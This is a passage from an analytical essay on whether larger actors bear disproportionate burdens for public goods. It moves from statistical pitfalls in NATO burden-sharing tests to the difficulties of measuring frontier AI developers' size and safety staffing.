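Statisticians have long disagreed about how to interpret this. Kronmal (1993), in *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited*, complained that researchers had largely ignored warnings about ratios from Pearson and others. Prairie and Bird thought ecologists had applied the warnings too broadly and were rejecting good hypotheses. They saw nothing wrong with a correlation between variables that share a term, as long as these are the variables of interest and they don't share a large measurement error. But they thought the inference can be spurious, for instance if someone treats a correlation between two ratios as evidence about the numerators alone. *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs (DAGs)* (2022) similarly argues that these associations are neither erroneous nor biased, but that people often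 attribute them to the wrong cause.

Prairie and Bird are mostly right about burden. If contributions are unrelated to size, larger actors do give up a smaller fraction of what they have, and a strongly negative coefficient correctly describes this. But it does not show that small actors are making up for large ones, or that being large makes an actor hold back. Their defence works only if the fraction is meaningful. Dividing safety budgets by the length of each company's name would also produce a negative correlation with name length, but that ratio would not measure burden.

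*Dealing with 'the spectre of "spurious" correlations'* (2022) describes one proposed safeguard, a randomisation test that compares the observed correlation with what random numbers would produce. The obvious version here would shuffle the contributions among the actors many times, recalculate the burdens and check how unusual the real coefficient is. But this tests whether b is 0, and we want to know whether it is above 1. If contributions were roughly proportional to size, the real coefficient would be near zero. Compared with the shuffled coefficients, which centre on −0.65, that could look like strong evidence that large actors carry more. The ordinary rank test shuffles the burdens instead, so it tests the right hypothesis.

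### Errors in measured size

Suppose two companies both have a true size of 100 and both contribute 5. An analyst estimates their sizes as 110 and 90, which makes their burdens 4.5% and 5.6%. The company that looks larger now has the lower burden, purely because of the errors, and the pair counts against the exploitation hypothesis. Errors in measured contributions only add noise to the burdens, which weakens whatever correlation there is.

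Sandler and Shimizu write that the Spearman test is robust to outliers and small measurement errors because it uses ranks. They are right about outliers. In simulations in *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes* (2024), an outlier could distort the ordinary correlation even in samples of 200, while Spearman's coefficient remained robust. The claim about measurement errors is weaker, because ranks remove an error only if it is too small to change anyone's place, and the burdens being ranked can be very close together. In Sandler and Shimizu's figures for 2010, eight of the 27 allies spent between 1.15% and 1.33% of GDP on defence. Raising Spain's figure from 1.21% to 1.34% would move it past three other countries.

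Medical researchers and biologists have a well-developed theory of this problem because they often compare the change in a measurement with its starting value. An error in the first reading affects both the starting value and the change, just as an error in size affects both rankings. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (Fontanari and Santos, 2025) illustrates this with simulated blood pressure readings. The simulated treatment works equally well on average whatever a patient's starting pressure, but patients with high first readings still appear to improve more because some of those readings were high by chance.

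The size of the effect depends on R, the share of the variance in the measured values that reflects true differences. If the true relationship is flat, the expected slope is R − 1. R was about 0.69 in the blood pressure example, so the expected slope was −0.31. The equivalent of a flat relationship in the burden test is proportional contributions, with b equal to 1. For other values of b, the expected slope of log burden on measured log size is

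bR − 1

If b is 1.2 and R is 0.8, this comes to −0.04. Burden truly rises with size, but the data show it falling slightly.

Errors in measured size matter more when the actors are closer in size. NATO's largest economy in 1964 was more than a thousand times the size of its smallest. If contributions were proportional to size apart from scatter like that in the 1964 burdens, and the GNP figures had random errors of about 10%, the expected correlation between size and burden would be about −0.01, too small to notice. But for a group of companies whose log size has a spread of only 0.5, the expected correlation is −0.32 if the size estimates are typically off by about a quarter and true burdens also vary by about a quarter. Sandler and Shimizu's confidence is therefore reasonable for errors in the GDP of NATO members, but it does not extend to a handful of similarly sized companies whose size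 outsiders have to estimate.

Curran (2014), in *Monte Carlo error analyses of Spearman's rank test*, noted that astronomers usually quote Spearman coefficients without allowing for measurement error, and described ways to include it. In the simplest, the analyst changes every figure at random within its plausible range, recalculates the coefficient, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the coefficient varies. For burdens, each changed size has to be used in both the size ranking and the division, otherwise the simulation leaves out the shared error that distorts the pattern. The simulated coefficients contain both the original and the simulated error, so their average isn't a corrected estimate.

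Correcting the slope is harder. Fontanari and Santos found that one popular correction is biased, and that another is unbiased in theory but too variable to be much use in small or moderate samples. They recommend leaving the slope uncorrected and comparing it with R − 1 instead of zero. This requires an outside estimate of R, for example from two independent sources for the same actors' sizes.

### The same contributions with two size measures

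Even perfectly accurate figures can give opposite answers. Here are three actors whose contributions stay the same while the size measure changes:

| Actor | Contribution | Size, first measure | Burden | Size, second measure | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1.50 | 4 | 0.75 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 2.00 | 16 | 0.50 |

Both measures of size rank the actors in the same order, but burden rises with size on the first (rank correlation +1) and falls with size on the second (−1).

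The second measure is the square of the first, so it widens the gaps between the actors. Comparing A and C, contributions grow as the 1.5 power of the first measure but only as the 0.75 power of the second. A rank correlation normally stays the same if we stretch one of the variables without changing its order. In the burden test it can change, because contributions are divided by size and stretching size can reorder the resulting ratios. A measure that puts the actors further apart will tend to make the large ones appear to contribute less for their size.

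Size is a stand-in for how much an actor values the public good, so the coefficient from the first measure is more believable if safety is worth four times as much to C as to A, and the coefficient from the second is more believable if it is worth 16 times as much. An analyst who doesn't know which ratio is closer to the truth should report both coefficients.

### Regressing contribution on size

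Fitting a straight line that predicts log contribution from log size is more informative than the rank test, because the slope estimates b directly. Under the exploitation hypothesis, b is greater than 1, so the relevant test compares the slope with 1. Statistical software compares it with 0 by default, which would only show that larger actors contribute more in total.

For Olson and Zeckhauser's 14 allies in 1964, the slope is 1.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.05 to 1.27. So an ally with ten times the GNP of another tended to spend about 14.5 times as much on defence, which made its burden about 45% higher. A rank correlation can't provide a figure like this, because if contributions followed the power law exactly, it would be +1 whether b was 1.01 or 2.

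Luxembourg, which has by far the smallest economy and the lowest burden, strongly influences the regression line. Without it, the slope falls to 1.10, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.22. The regression also can't include actors that contribute nothing, because zero has no logarithm. Adding a small amount to every contribution avoids this problem, but the result can then depend on the amount chosen.

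Bad size data and a stretched size measure also affect the regression. Regressing log burden on log size gives a slope of exactly b − 1, with the same standard error as regressing log contribution on log size, so the two regressions contain the same information. If measured size contains random error, the estimated b shrinks to bR.

An elasticity above 1 also doesn't prove free-riding. Olson and Zeckhauser point out in a footnote that a large country might spend proportionately more on defence even in isolation, if demand for defence rises faster than income. A slope of 1.16 could then appear among countries that had never formed an alliance.

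### Ranking by one measure and dividing by another

Another option is to use two size measures, for example ranking companies by compute and dividing their contributions by revenue. If the errors in the two measures are independent, overestimating a company's revenue no longer moves it up the size ranking, so the bias from shared error disappears.

Most of the other artefact remains, because different measures of size are usually correlated. If contributions are unrelated to either measure, the expected coefficient is the result of the earlier formula, with s as the spread of the divisor, multiplied by the correlation between the two log size measures. With equal spreads and a correlation of 0.9, it is −0.64 instead of −0.71.

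Using two measures can also change the question. If we rank the 1964 allies by GNP but divide their defence budgets by population, the Spearman coefficient rises from 0.49 to about 0.81. This doesn't show that the original figure was too low, since the larger allies also tended to be richer per head. A better remedy is to use two independent estimates of the *same* measure, one for the ranking and one for the division. This keeps the original question and still removes the shared error, provided the two estimates don't come from the same flawed source.

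### Testing how members respond to each other

Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, raise a more basic objection that none of these remedies addresses. Larger countries have wider military interests, so the United States would spend a larger share of its income on defence than Denmark even if NATO did not exist. They argue that a correlation between size and burden can identify free-riding only if it fully accounts for such differences, which they doubt anyone can do.

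They looked at growth in military spending instead of its level. For 12 allies between 1956 and 1988, they estimated how strongly each country's spending responded to growth in American spending, and to growth in Soviet spending in years when it outpaced American growth. They called a country a free-rider if the two responses added up to less than 1. They reasoned that an ally does its part if it fully matches American increases, fully matches the Soviet increases that would otherwise shift the military balance, or partly matches both, with responses that add up to at least 1.

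By this definition, every ally except Portugal was a free-rider in the main analysis, although West Germany's status was uncertain in further checks. Norway's responses add up to about 0.51 and Britain's to −0.36. But the degree of free-riding was almost uncorrelated with GDP (0.10, or −0.12 without Portugal). Without Portugal, allies next to the Warsaw Pact or a short distance from it by sea tended to free-ride less. These results support the claim that small allies free-ride on the largest one, but contradict the claim that the smallest free-ride most. According to Statecraft Lab (2021), the political scientist Josh Alley likewise found that free-riding based on economic weight is unusual in alliances.

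The threshold of 1 is very demanding. An ally that set its budget for its own reasons and ignored both superpowers would score 0 and count as a serious free-rider. The method can also miss real free-riding, as Plümper and Neumayer acknowledge. An ally that starts by spending far too little and then increases its spending in step with the United States would pass the test every year.

A second group of studies, mainly by Justin George and Todd Sandler, counts only a negative response to the other allies' spending as free-riding. They predict each ally's log military spending from a weighted total of what the other allies spend, often with more weight on nearby countries. They include GDP as a predictor instead of dividing spending by it. By this test, an ally that did not respond to the others' spending would not be free-riding, and neither would one that raised its spending by 0.5% when the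 United States raised its own by 1%.

These studies do find negative responses, but the estimates depend on the details of the analysis. George and Sandler's *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels* (2024) splits spending into categories and finds the most free-riding in equipment, followed by operations and maintenance, and then personnel. The responses also varied with the weights.

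Kuokštytė and Kuokštis (2024), in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, criticised this line of work for ignoring that military budgets change slowly. In their data for 1975–2021, a model without last year's budget implied that an ally cuts its spending by 0.046% when all the others raise theirs by 1%. Including last year's budget reduced the estimated immediate cut to 0.016%, but the effect builds up over time. After 15 years of permanently higher spending by the others, the cumulative cut was between 0.21% and 0.31%, depending on the period used for the estimate.

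All these tests need many years of figures. Plümper and Neumayer had 395 yearly observations. Five companies with three years of data each would give 15 observations and only ten year-to-year changes.

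## Five frontier developers ranked by revenue, valuation, compute and capability

Even the single size figure that the rank test needs is hard to get for AI companies. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The five usually compared are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind, a division of Alphabet; Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division of Meta; and SpaceXAI, which was called xAI until SpaceX bought it.

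### The case for each measure, and the objection

Revenue is the closest thing a company has to GDP, and the argument for using it is that it indicates ability to pay. But young AI companies spend their investors' money as well as their customers'. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, puts Anthropic's revenue for 2025 at $4.5 billion and its expenses at $9.7 billion. Z.ai, a smaller Chinese developer, earned $27 million in the first half of 2025 and spent $312 million. Revenue clearly didn't limit what either company could afford. Cash may be a better guide. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, more than eight times its revenue for the quarter.

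Valuation is what investors think a company's future profits are worth. It comes closest to the original theory, in which size stands for how much a member values the common good. A company that expects large profits from AI has a lot to lose if a disaster turns the public or governments against the technology. But valuation covers only what shareholders stand to gain or lose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, explains that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must also weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct. A valuation might also rise because investors expect a company to spend less on safety.

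Share prices also move much faster than GDP. On 17 November 2026, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. Investors in the offering paid $83, and when trading began two days later the price reached $114.99 during the day, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that it closed just over $97. If we divide Anthropic's safety contribution by its valuation, its burden was 28% lower at the day's peak than at the offer price.

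One argument for ranking developers by compute, or computing capacity, is that safety researchers need chips for their experiments, so a developer with more chips can contribute more. Another is that a developer with more chips can train more powerful models and run more copies of them, which makes compute a rough measure of the risk that developer creates. The main objections are that many chips are used for harmless work such as choosing advertisements, that two developers with the same number of chips can produce very different models, and that outsiders usually have to estimate the number.

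Capability is a more direct measure of risk, since a model that can help with a cyberattack is dangerous however few chips it took to train. But capability scores generally have no natural zero. Such scores can rank developers, but dividing by them makes no sense. Suppose an index gives two developers scores of 150 and 120, and they employ 40 and 30 safety researchers. Dividing researchers by score gives burdens of 0.27 and 0.25, so the more capable developer carries more. Subtracting 100 from every score keeps the order and the gaps the same, but the burdens become 0.8 and 1.5, so the less capable developer carries more.

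Using compute or capability as a measure of risk also changes the question to whether the companies that create most of the danger do proportionately more about it, rather than how their contributions compare with their benefits. That question is reasonable, and perhaps closer to what people mean when they say that large AI companies should do more, but a positive coefficient would not be evidence for the exploitation hypothesis.

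### The figures

The compute estimates come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). They are in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI gives each range a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives Anthropic's exact quarterly revenue from an amended prospectus. The evidence on OpenAI is thinner. In August, Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) said that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on their latest reported run rates, which estimate annual revenue from a short period. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation dates from a March funding round and comes from a reference site, Your AI Reference (2026).

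SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion when it listed in June, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. CBS News reported that Anthropic's peak share price valued it at more than $2 trillion. Anthropic's shares closed their first trading day 16% below that peak, so the company was then worth at least about $1.7 trillion.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says that the developers with the most compute don't necessarily have the best models. It treats OpenAI and Anthropic as the top two in capability and places DeepMind behind them in agentic coding, where a model carries out programming tasks largely by itself.

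| Developer | Compute at end of 2025, millions of H100-equivalents, with 90% range; Epoch AI | Revenue | Valuation | Capability, May 2026; Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Run rate below Anthropic's $65 billion, August 2026; Axios | $852 billion, March 2026; Your AI Reference | Top two |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Part of Alphabet's | Part of Alphabet's | Behind the top two in agentic coding |
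| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | $17.0 billion, third quarter of 2026; Rijo | At least about $1.7 trillion, 19 November 2026; from CBS News and Stan | Top two |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Part of Meta's | Part of Meta's | Trying to catch up |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) | Part of SpaceX's | SpaceX as a whole: $1.77 trillion, June 2026; Nolan | Not placed |

The capability column gives only a partial order of the developers, and only for one kind of work. Rankings can change considerably in six months, so an analyst should use one from the same month as the safety figures.

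Of the five developers, the one with the most compute has less than three times as much as the one with the least. This gap is small enough for errors in the estimates to distort the test.

### How Epoch AI estimates compute

Epoch AI counts the chips each developer can use, regardless of who owns them, and excludes capacity that a parent company rents to others. It converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents by comparing the manufacturers' figures for 8-bit operations per second. It doesn't model how heavily the chips are used.

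Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute from the electrical capacity of its data centres. OpenAI disclosed that this was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling shortly before, and uses the power draw of each generation to work out how many chips that capacity could run. The estimate's range allows for rounding, for the delay between selling a chip and switching it on, and for a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads. As a check, Epoch AI converted OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion into chips at typical rental prices, which gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million from electricity.

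For Anthropic the key input is 1.4 gigawatts, from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. A company raising money has an obvious reason to make a rival look small, and Epoch AI uses a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. About half of this power probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver fewer operations per watt than the rest of Anthropic's fleet. The blended figure is 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so

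1,377 megawatts × 865 = 1.19 million

Anthropic's main Amazon campus in Indiana provides some support for this, as it alone had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

DeepMind and Meta's lab are harder because they share chips with the rest of their companies. Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch AI estimates 69% were up and running. It then has to guess how many of those served DeepMind. Alphabet's finance chief said that around half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud, the business that sells computing to outside customers. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half, for running its Gemini models for businesses, and 57% of the other half. Together this makes 46%:

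4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 = 1.58 million

Epoch AI says both percentages involve "significant guesswork". It uses a similar method for Meta, which owned about 2.31 million H100-equivalents, 74% of them running. Epoch AI assigns 52% of those to the lab and most of the rest to the systems that recommend posts and advertisements, then adds about 91,000 for rented chips.

The range for SpaceXAI is much narrower. Nearly all of its chips were in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, and SpaceX's own statements, including its May 2026 prospectus, establish most of the numbers. The prospectus also helps limit the estimate for chips SpaceXAI rented elsewhere. Two expense lines for infrastructure and cloud computing rose by about $1.8 billion in total in 2025, and part of that increase must have been for SpaceX's own buildings and equipment. Epoch AI concludes that the rented chips amounted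 to only 30,000 to 120,000 H100-equivalents.

These figures are now almost a year old, and some have changed a lot. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic's Indiana campus also grew by about 200,000 in the first half of the year. If Anthropic kept all its other compute, these two additions alone would bring it to about 1.67 million. SpaceXAI still had about 1.1 million in mid-2026 because SpaceX was expanding Colossus 2 at the same time. Epoch AI has not formally estimated OpenAI's or Anthropic's total for 2026, but in May it cited outside forecasts that each would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which would put them level.

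### Anthropic's compute as a share of OpenAI's

For 2025 there are three ways to compare these two developers, and they disagree:

- By cloud spending, Anthropic had 42% as much as OpenAI ($6.8 billion against $16.3 billion).
- By Epoch AI's chip estimates, it had 68% (1.19 million against 1.74 million).
- By reported power, it had about 74% (1.4 gigawatts against 1.9).

Suppose Anthropic contributed 55% as much to safety as OpenAI. Its burden would be about 30% higher than OpenAI's if we divide each company's contribution by its spending, and about 20% lower if we divide by its chips.

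The measures differ partly because spending covers the whole year, while chips and power are measured on its last day, so a company that grew mostly in the autumn looks smaller by spending. Anthropic also looks smaller by spending because it used many Amazon and Google chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's for the same performance. Its share is a bit lower when measured in chips than in power because its Trainium2 chips are less efficient.

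The two chip estimates also differ in what they cover. Both companies' models run on cloud services operated by others, such as Microsoft's Azure. Epoch AI includes this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, but probably not for OpenAI, which didn't pay for it. Counting it could add up to about 25% to OpenAI's total. At that upper limit, Anthropic's total would be 55% of OpenAI's rather than 68%.

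More recent spending figures make Anthropic look larger. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter. If it spent the same amount in the fourth quarter, its total for the year would be about $28.7 billion, or 57% of the $50 billion that OpenAI's president has said his company would spend. But $5.0 billion of the third-quarter spending went on short-term contracts, which Anthropic describes in its amended prospectus as much more expensive than its multi-year ones. Anthropic got relatively many chips per dollar in 2025 and may well have got fewer in 2026, so spending is a poor measure of how many chips it uses.

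### Final training runs, research and serving customers

"Compute" can mean three different amounts. The smallest is the compute used in the final training run, which produces the model that a company releases. Research compute also includes experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Total compute adds inference, which is running models to answer customers' requests.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of final training runs with total spending on research compute. They took research spending from stock market filings for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and from an earlier estimate for OpenAI. To estimate the cost of the final runs, they divided the number of operations each run needed by the number a chip realistically performs in an hour, then multiplied by the chip's hourly rent. Final runs accounted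 for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model.

The choice of compute measure greatly affects relative size. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute and MiniMax spent $141 million, in periods that only partly overlap, which makes OpenAI about 35 times as large. Measured by final training runs, OpenAI was about 15 times as large.

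Anthropic also devoted a smaller share of its spending to serving customers than OpenAI did. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion of its $6.8 billion in 2025 on research and $2.7 billion on serving customers (inference). OpenAI split its spending roughly in half. Anthropic spent about 51% as much as OpenAI on research but only about 33% as much on serving customers.

The best measure of size depends on what size is meant to represent. Research compute is the most suitable measure of capacity, because a developer could draw on it to give safety research more chips. If size stands for risk, compute used in the final training run gives some indication of how powerful a single model may be, and inference compute better indicates how widely people use it. The final run is not necessarily a good measure of a whole company, even though discussions of legal thresholds often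 refer to it.

### Annual revenue and run rate

A run rate is revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a year, for example one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a company growing at 5% a year, it is almost the same as annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so its run rate and annual revenue differ greatly.

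In the autumn of 2026, any of these could have passed for Anthropic's yearly revenue:

- $4.5 billion, its revenue in the last full calendar year
- about $35 billion, its revenue over the twelve months to September 2026
- $68 billion, four times its third-quarter revenue
- about $81 billion, its run rate on 31 October, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026)

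The second figure combines the reported $33.2 billion for January to September with about $2 billion for the last quarter of 2025 (the $4.5 billion minus the first three quarters). The largest figure is 18 times the smallest, so dividing the same safety budget by each would produce an 18-fold difference in burden.

Run rate and annual revenue are easy to confuse. Your AI Reference gives Anthropic's annual revenue for 2025 as $10 billion, more than twice Epoch AI's figure. The $10 billion is probably a mislabeled run rate, since it is close to the company's run rate of $9 billion at the end of that year. Comparing one company's run rate with another's annual revenue would be misleading.

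The Axios comparison also needs care because the two companies' latest reported run rates may come from different months. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If OpenAI's figure was several months older, part of the gap was growth at OpenAI that nobody had reported yet.

Revenue should cover the same period as the contribution. Annual revenue goes with a safety budget for the same year, while a count of safety staff in October goes better with October's revenue run rate. Even a three-month mismatch matters. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, so dividing by the later quarter's revenue instead of the earlier quarter's cuts its measured burden by about a third.

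### Gross and net booking of cloud sales

When a business buys access to Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the cloud company keeps part of the money. Anthropic uses gross booking, counting the whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's part as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Until 2026 OpenAI used net booking for sales of its models through Microsoft, counting only the 20% it received. Under these methods, a $100 sale through a cloud company added $100 to Anthropic's revenue but only $20 to OpenAI's.

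The effect on Anthropic's total is large because nearly half of its revenue comes through cloud marketplaces. If half of its $17.0 billion in third-quarter revenue did, and the cloud companies kept 20% to 40%, which is Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, net revenue would be between $13.6 billion and $15.3 billion. OpenAI has claimed a larger difference, estimating that its own accounting standards would have taken $8 billion off Anthropic's $30 billion run rate in early 2026. Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI subtracted computing costs as well as the cloud companies' share.

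Both methods are legal. The net figure is a better measure of ability to pay, since a company can't spend money that Amazon keeps. The gross figure better reflects how much people use the models. Analysts shouldn't compare one company's gross revenue with another's net revenue, which a comparison of the published totals may do. Adjusting OpenAI's recent figures is not straightforward. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue when Microsoft runs its models, so this use adds nothing to OpenAI's revenue by either method.

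### The lab or its parent company

OpenAI and Anthropic are independent, but the other three developers belong to parent companies with far more revenue, most of which has little to do with selling AI models. Meta's advertising brings in over $200 billion a year, and Epoch AI describes Google's advertising revenue as similar.

Counting the parent company instead of the lab also changes the compute figures. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, more than twice DeepMind's estimated share. Meta as a whole had about 1.8 million, including rented chips, which puts it slightly above OpenAI instead of well below it. Counting the parent can also count the same chips twice, because Google rents some of them to Anthropic.

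The parent is the better choice for measuring ability to pay, because Alphabet decides how much DeepMind can spend and can fund it from advertising profits whatever the lab earns. The lab makes more sense for measuring contribution to risk, because Alphabet also uses chips for tasks, such as ranking photos, that have no bearing on the dangers of frontier models. Either way, the analyst has to measure size and safety contribution for the same organisation. Dividing DeepMind's safety staff by Alphabet's revenue would leave out the people elsewhere in Alphabet who work on product safety, and would make DeepMind look negligent.

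Public accounts don't always separate an AI lab from the rest of its parent company. Alphabet's costs for "Alphabet-level activities" were $16.8 billion in 2025. These were mainly for shared AI research, but they also included some philanthropy, legal costs and staff administration. The "AI" segment in SpaceX's prospectus combines the lab with the social network X, so the segment's $1.18 billion of research spending in 2024 is an upper limit for the lab. SpaceX's $1.77 trillion valuation also covers rockets and satellites.

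### How the order changes

OpenAI had the most compute of the five labs at the end of 2025, followed by DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. The order of the first two is very uncertain because DeepMind's estimated range extends both above and below OpenAI's. If we count their parent companies' chips instead, the order is Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX.

Alphabet and Meta have far more revenue than OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had more revenue than Anthropic in 2025, but Anthropic was ahead by August 2026. Anthropic also has the higher valuation. If both companies made the same contribution to safety, Anthropic's burden would be 46% higher than OpenAI's when the contribution is divided by chips, but half of OpenAI's when it is divided by the valuations in the table. Some of the difference by valuation arises because one valuation is from November and the other is from March.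 With Anthropic's late May valuation of $965 billion, its burden would be 12% lower than OpenAI's.

Capability moves DeepMind down from second to third, at least for agentic coding in May 2026, and leaves Meta behind it.

SpaceX has the most confusing position. Its lab, SpaceXAI, has the least compute of the five, yet SpaceX's valuation in June was more than twice OpenAI's in March. SpaceX also rents chips to competitors: Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, Google has paid $920 million a month since October 2026, and the start-up Reflection AI pays $150 million a month. Together these contracts are worth about $28 billion a year. Each one raises SpaceX's revenue and leaves SpaceXAI with less compute. The largest also gives more compute to Anthropic, another developer in the ranking.

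## Safety staff and safety compute in frontier developers

The simplest measure of an AI company's contribution is the number of people who work on safety. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (not the Olson who studied NATO) published a count for four companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson 2026). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and SpaceXAI had about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. Olson called the count a rough estimate, and Mentat notes that the counting method is undisclosed.

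Mentat also mentions reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at SpaceXAI, though Olson's total may not be based on these figures. The OpenAI figure is better supported than the rest. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, gave it during the 2026 court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026).

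Safety staff at Anthropic and DeepMind are harder to count. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff their safety teams had. Five companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but did not give their sizes. SpaceXAI did not reply, and the index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, which fits the report that it had two or three safety staff.

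Total headcount is also changing quickly. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an anonymous blog post, puts OpenAI at about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and Anthropic at about 1,500, and says OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. At that size, OpenAI would need about 356 safety staff to keep the same proportion. Its job advertisements don't suggest that research was the priority. Denain and Hutcheson's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026) found that in early March, research made up 7% of OpenAI's open roles, and sales and related work made up 28%. At Anthropic, the shares were 12% and 31%. But the study did not separate safety from other roles, and a single advertisement can lead to ten hires or none.

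### What counts as a safety job

Kolter's 200 people do different jobs. Some build guardrails and run evaluations, some assess severe risks under OpenAI's "preparedness framework", and some work on alignment, which means training models to act in line with human values. Others write the model spec, a document on how the models should behave, or carry out investigations.

The Future of Life Institute used a narrower definition in its survey. It covered technical research, such as interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, and asked companies to distinguish long-term research from immediate product safety. Z.ai's team works on product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules. If "safety staff" means only alignment researchers, Z.ai's reported contribution falls from more than ten people to none.

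The definition of safety staff can also reverse how two companies rank. Suppose one has 4,000 employees, with 50 alignment researchers and 150 people in red-teaming (attacking the company's own models to find weaknesses), misuse enforcement, security and policy. The other has 1,500 employees, with 40 alignment researchers and 15 people in the other jobs. Alignment researchers make up 1.3% of the first company's employees and 2.7% of the second's, but when the other jobs are included, the shares are 5.0% and 3.7%. A broad definition will tend to favour companies with many users, because they have more misuse to deal with.

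For testing the exploitation hypothesis, the best count would include all staff whose work benefits people outside the company, but job titles are a poor guide to who they are. Published alignment research helps rival developers. Staff who ban scammers protect people who have never used the product. Security staff protect the company's property, but they also keep thieves from getting a dangerous model. A policy team might support regulation or lobby against it.

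Reorganisations make counts by team name even less reliable. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people, and its AGI readiness team. Kolter said other teams now do some of that research. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) nevertheless advised OpenAI to rebuild "lost safety team capacity". Intelligibberish reports that OpenAI also disbanded its seven-person Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and moved the members elsewhere in the company. Whether that reduced OpenAI's contribution to safety depends on what those people do now.

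### Part-time safety work and AI agents

A count of full-time safety staff leaves out people who work on safety as only part of their job. An engineer who trains models may spend a morning a week making them refuse dangerous requests. If 1,000 engineers each spent 5% of their time this way, their work would equal 50 full-time jobs, a quarter of OpenAI's reported safety staff. The institute's survey would have missed this work because it asked companies to count each person once, under their main team.

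AI agents are a newer problem for staff counts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company was saying its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. This figure covers AI research and development as a whole. If agents also did 26% of the safety research, 85 human safety researchers would account for the other 74%, and the total output would equal the work of about 115 people. The true adjustment could be much smaller, because Claude could lead a project without doing all of the work.

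Outsiders can't easily check how much safety agents contribute. The evaluation group METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". If developers with more compute run more safety agents, headcounts will understate large developers' contributions in particular.

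### The rank test on safety staff

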